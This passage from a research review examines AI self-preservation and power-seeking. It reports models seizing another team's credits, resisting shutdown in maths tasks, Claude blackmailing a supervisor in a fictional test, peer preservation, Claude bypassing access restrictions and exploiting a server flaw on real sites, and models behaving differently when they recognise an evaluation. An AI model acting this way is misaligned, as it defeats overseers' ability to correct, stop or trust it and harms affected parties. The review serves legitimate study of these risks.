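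The models also differed greatly in how often they took shortcuts. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 didn't take a shortcut in any run. In one task, a team was 500 credits short of what it needed to keep a service running, and the approved route was blocked. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, took the credits from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

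In a follow-up with the Gemini models, the researchers repeated the blocked versions of the three tasks with the most shortcuts. The models took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18. Giving them an extra option, an approved way to report that they were stuck, also reduced it to 4 of 18.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a larger British study, looked for the causes of such behaviour using more than 600,000 results from 23 models in 11 settings. In one setting, an AI assistant chose which messages a chief executive would see and could suppress one recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of the settings. Six were strategic, such as whether the AI faced replacement and whether its action would work. The others included the date and general instructions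 about how to behave.

According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, strategic features explained about half of the changes in behaviour. Giving a model a goal, or implying that its goal conflicted with what people wanted, multiplied the odds of an unapproved action by about 1.5, which would raise a 10% rate to about 14%. These two features had the largest effects of the strategic features, larger than any threat to the AI itself. The models were therefore partly responding to incentives, but they showed little sign of a strong general drive to survive. The researchers warn that choosing different features could have changed the share that strategic features explained.

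More training doesn't always strengthen these tendencies. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* tracks a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through training on problems whose answers a program could check. The researchers gave it 76 scenarios involving behaviour such as evading shutdown or copying itself. Signs of such behaviour appeared in 25% of responses at the earliest stage they tested, 46% early in the training on checkable problems, and 12% by the end.

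The peak is uncertain because the two AI judges that scored the answers agreed on only 55% of them at that point. They agreed on 88% at the end, so the low final figure is more reliable. But the test scored written answers, and the model did not have to give anything up to write that it would avoid shutdown.

### Staying on to finish the job

The best-known shutdown tests are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown and continued in 88% to 95% of runs.

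How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the user told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

The models may just have been trying to finish the maths. Their two instructions conflicted, and it may have been unclear which was more important. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this by explaining exactly how to comply, and three leading models stopped resisting altogether. They still complied when told that a more capable system would replace them. They also complied every time in another version, where the shutdown was due only after the model had finished its task.

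Thorstad also points out that the tests involved a single task, that resistance in them caused no serious harm, and that only Grok 4 kept resisting at a high rate after a clear instruction. He concludes that the tests are weak evidence about what a system would do if its actions threatened a catastrophe.

However, the task-completion explanation doesn't contradict the instrumental convergence thesis. Omohundro's chess robot also resists being switched off only because it couldn't play chess afterwards. The DeepMind results are evidence against a desire to stay on even when no task remains.

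If a model values staying on only because of its current task, a clear instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over the task may be enough to keep it from resisting. Such instructions are less reliable if the model has goals that last from one task to the next. Even without lasting goals, a system could conclude in each new task that staying on would help, and its users would have to anticipate every harmful way of completing the task.

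Some self-preserving behaviour may instead be imitation. In a fictional scenario used in a 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled its shutdown. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic attributes the behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour from newer models.

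Models have also acted to protect other models. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research on this "peer preservation". The researchers think the behavior may reflect patterns learned from human writing. Keeping another model running doesn't usually give a model more options of its own, so option value is a poor explanation for the behavior.

### Outside the laboratory

Claude has behaved similarly on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and got past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In other cases it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says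 the cases it has found had minimal effects.

These cases resemble the blocked tasks in *Instrumental Choices* because a restriction got in the way of something the model was trying to do. None of the categories Anthropic lists involves a model storing up access or money for later. But the incidents have no comparison group, so we can't tell how often Claude met a restriction and stopped, or whether it would have stopped more often if working around one had taken more time or money.

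Test results may not match what happens in real use either. After separate cybersecurity incidents involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic put two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of the same situation. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates the company found concerning. They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

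Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models that met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six made the safe choice less often in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model that mistakes a shutdown test for a test of whether it can finish a maths problem may therefore resist shutdown more than it would in real use.

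### An experiment with a price

Researchers could test whether a model values options apart from completing its task by offering it an option after the task is finished. Suppose the model can give up some of the points it has earned to keep a computer that would otherwise go to someone else. If another task arrives, having the computer will earn it 10 more points. The researchers would tell the model the chance of another task, make clear that either choice is acceptable, and vary the number of points required to keep the computer.

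| Chance of another task | Most that a model concerned only with the finished task would pay | Most that a model maximising its expected points would pay | Most that a model would pay if it also valued having the option at 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 8 |

Researchers could measure how well the model judges an option's usefulness by how quickly its highest acceptable price rises with the chance of another task. If the model would still pay when there will be no other task, that would show it likes options for their own sake. The power-seeking argument depends only on the model judging usefulness, because it treats options as a means to other goals.

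If the researchers mention a possible second task, though, they may in effect be telling the model to prepare for it. They should therefore also run a version that doesn't tell the model whether another task will follow and rewards it only for finishing the current one. If the model still gave up several points to keep its options open, without being asked to, that would be much better evidence of lasting goals than resistance in the middle of a maths test.

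Paying could still be a habit or an imitation of human caution. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend comparing cases where a model's action can change the outcome with cases where it can't. In this experiment, some models would learn that the computer will go to someone else even if they pay. A model paying for the option should then stop, while one following a habit might continue. Shin and Ariely's players similarly kept protecting doors they could have brought back for free.
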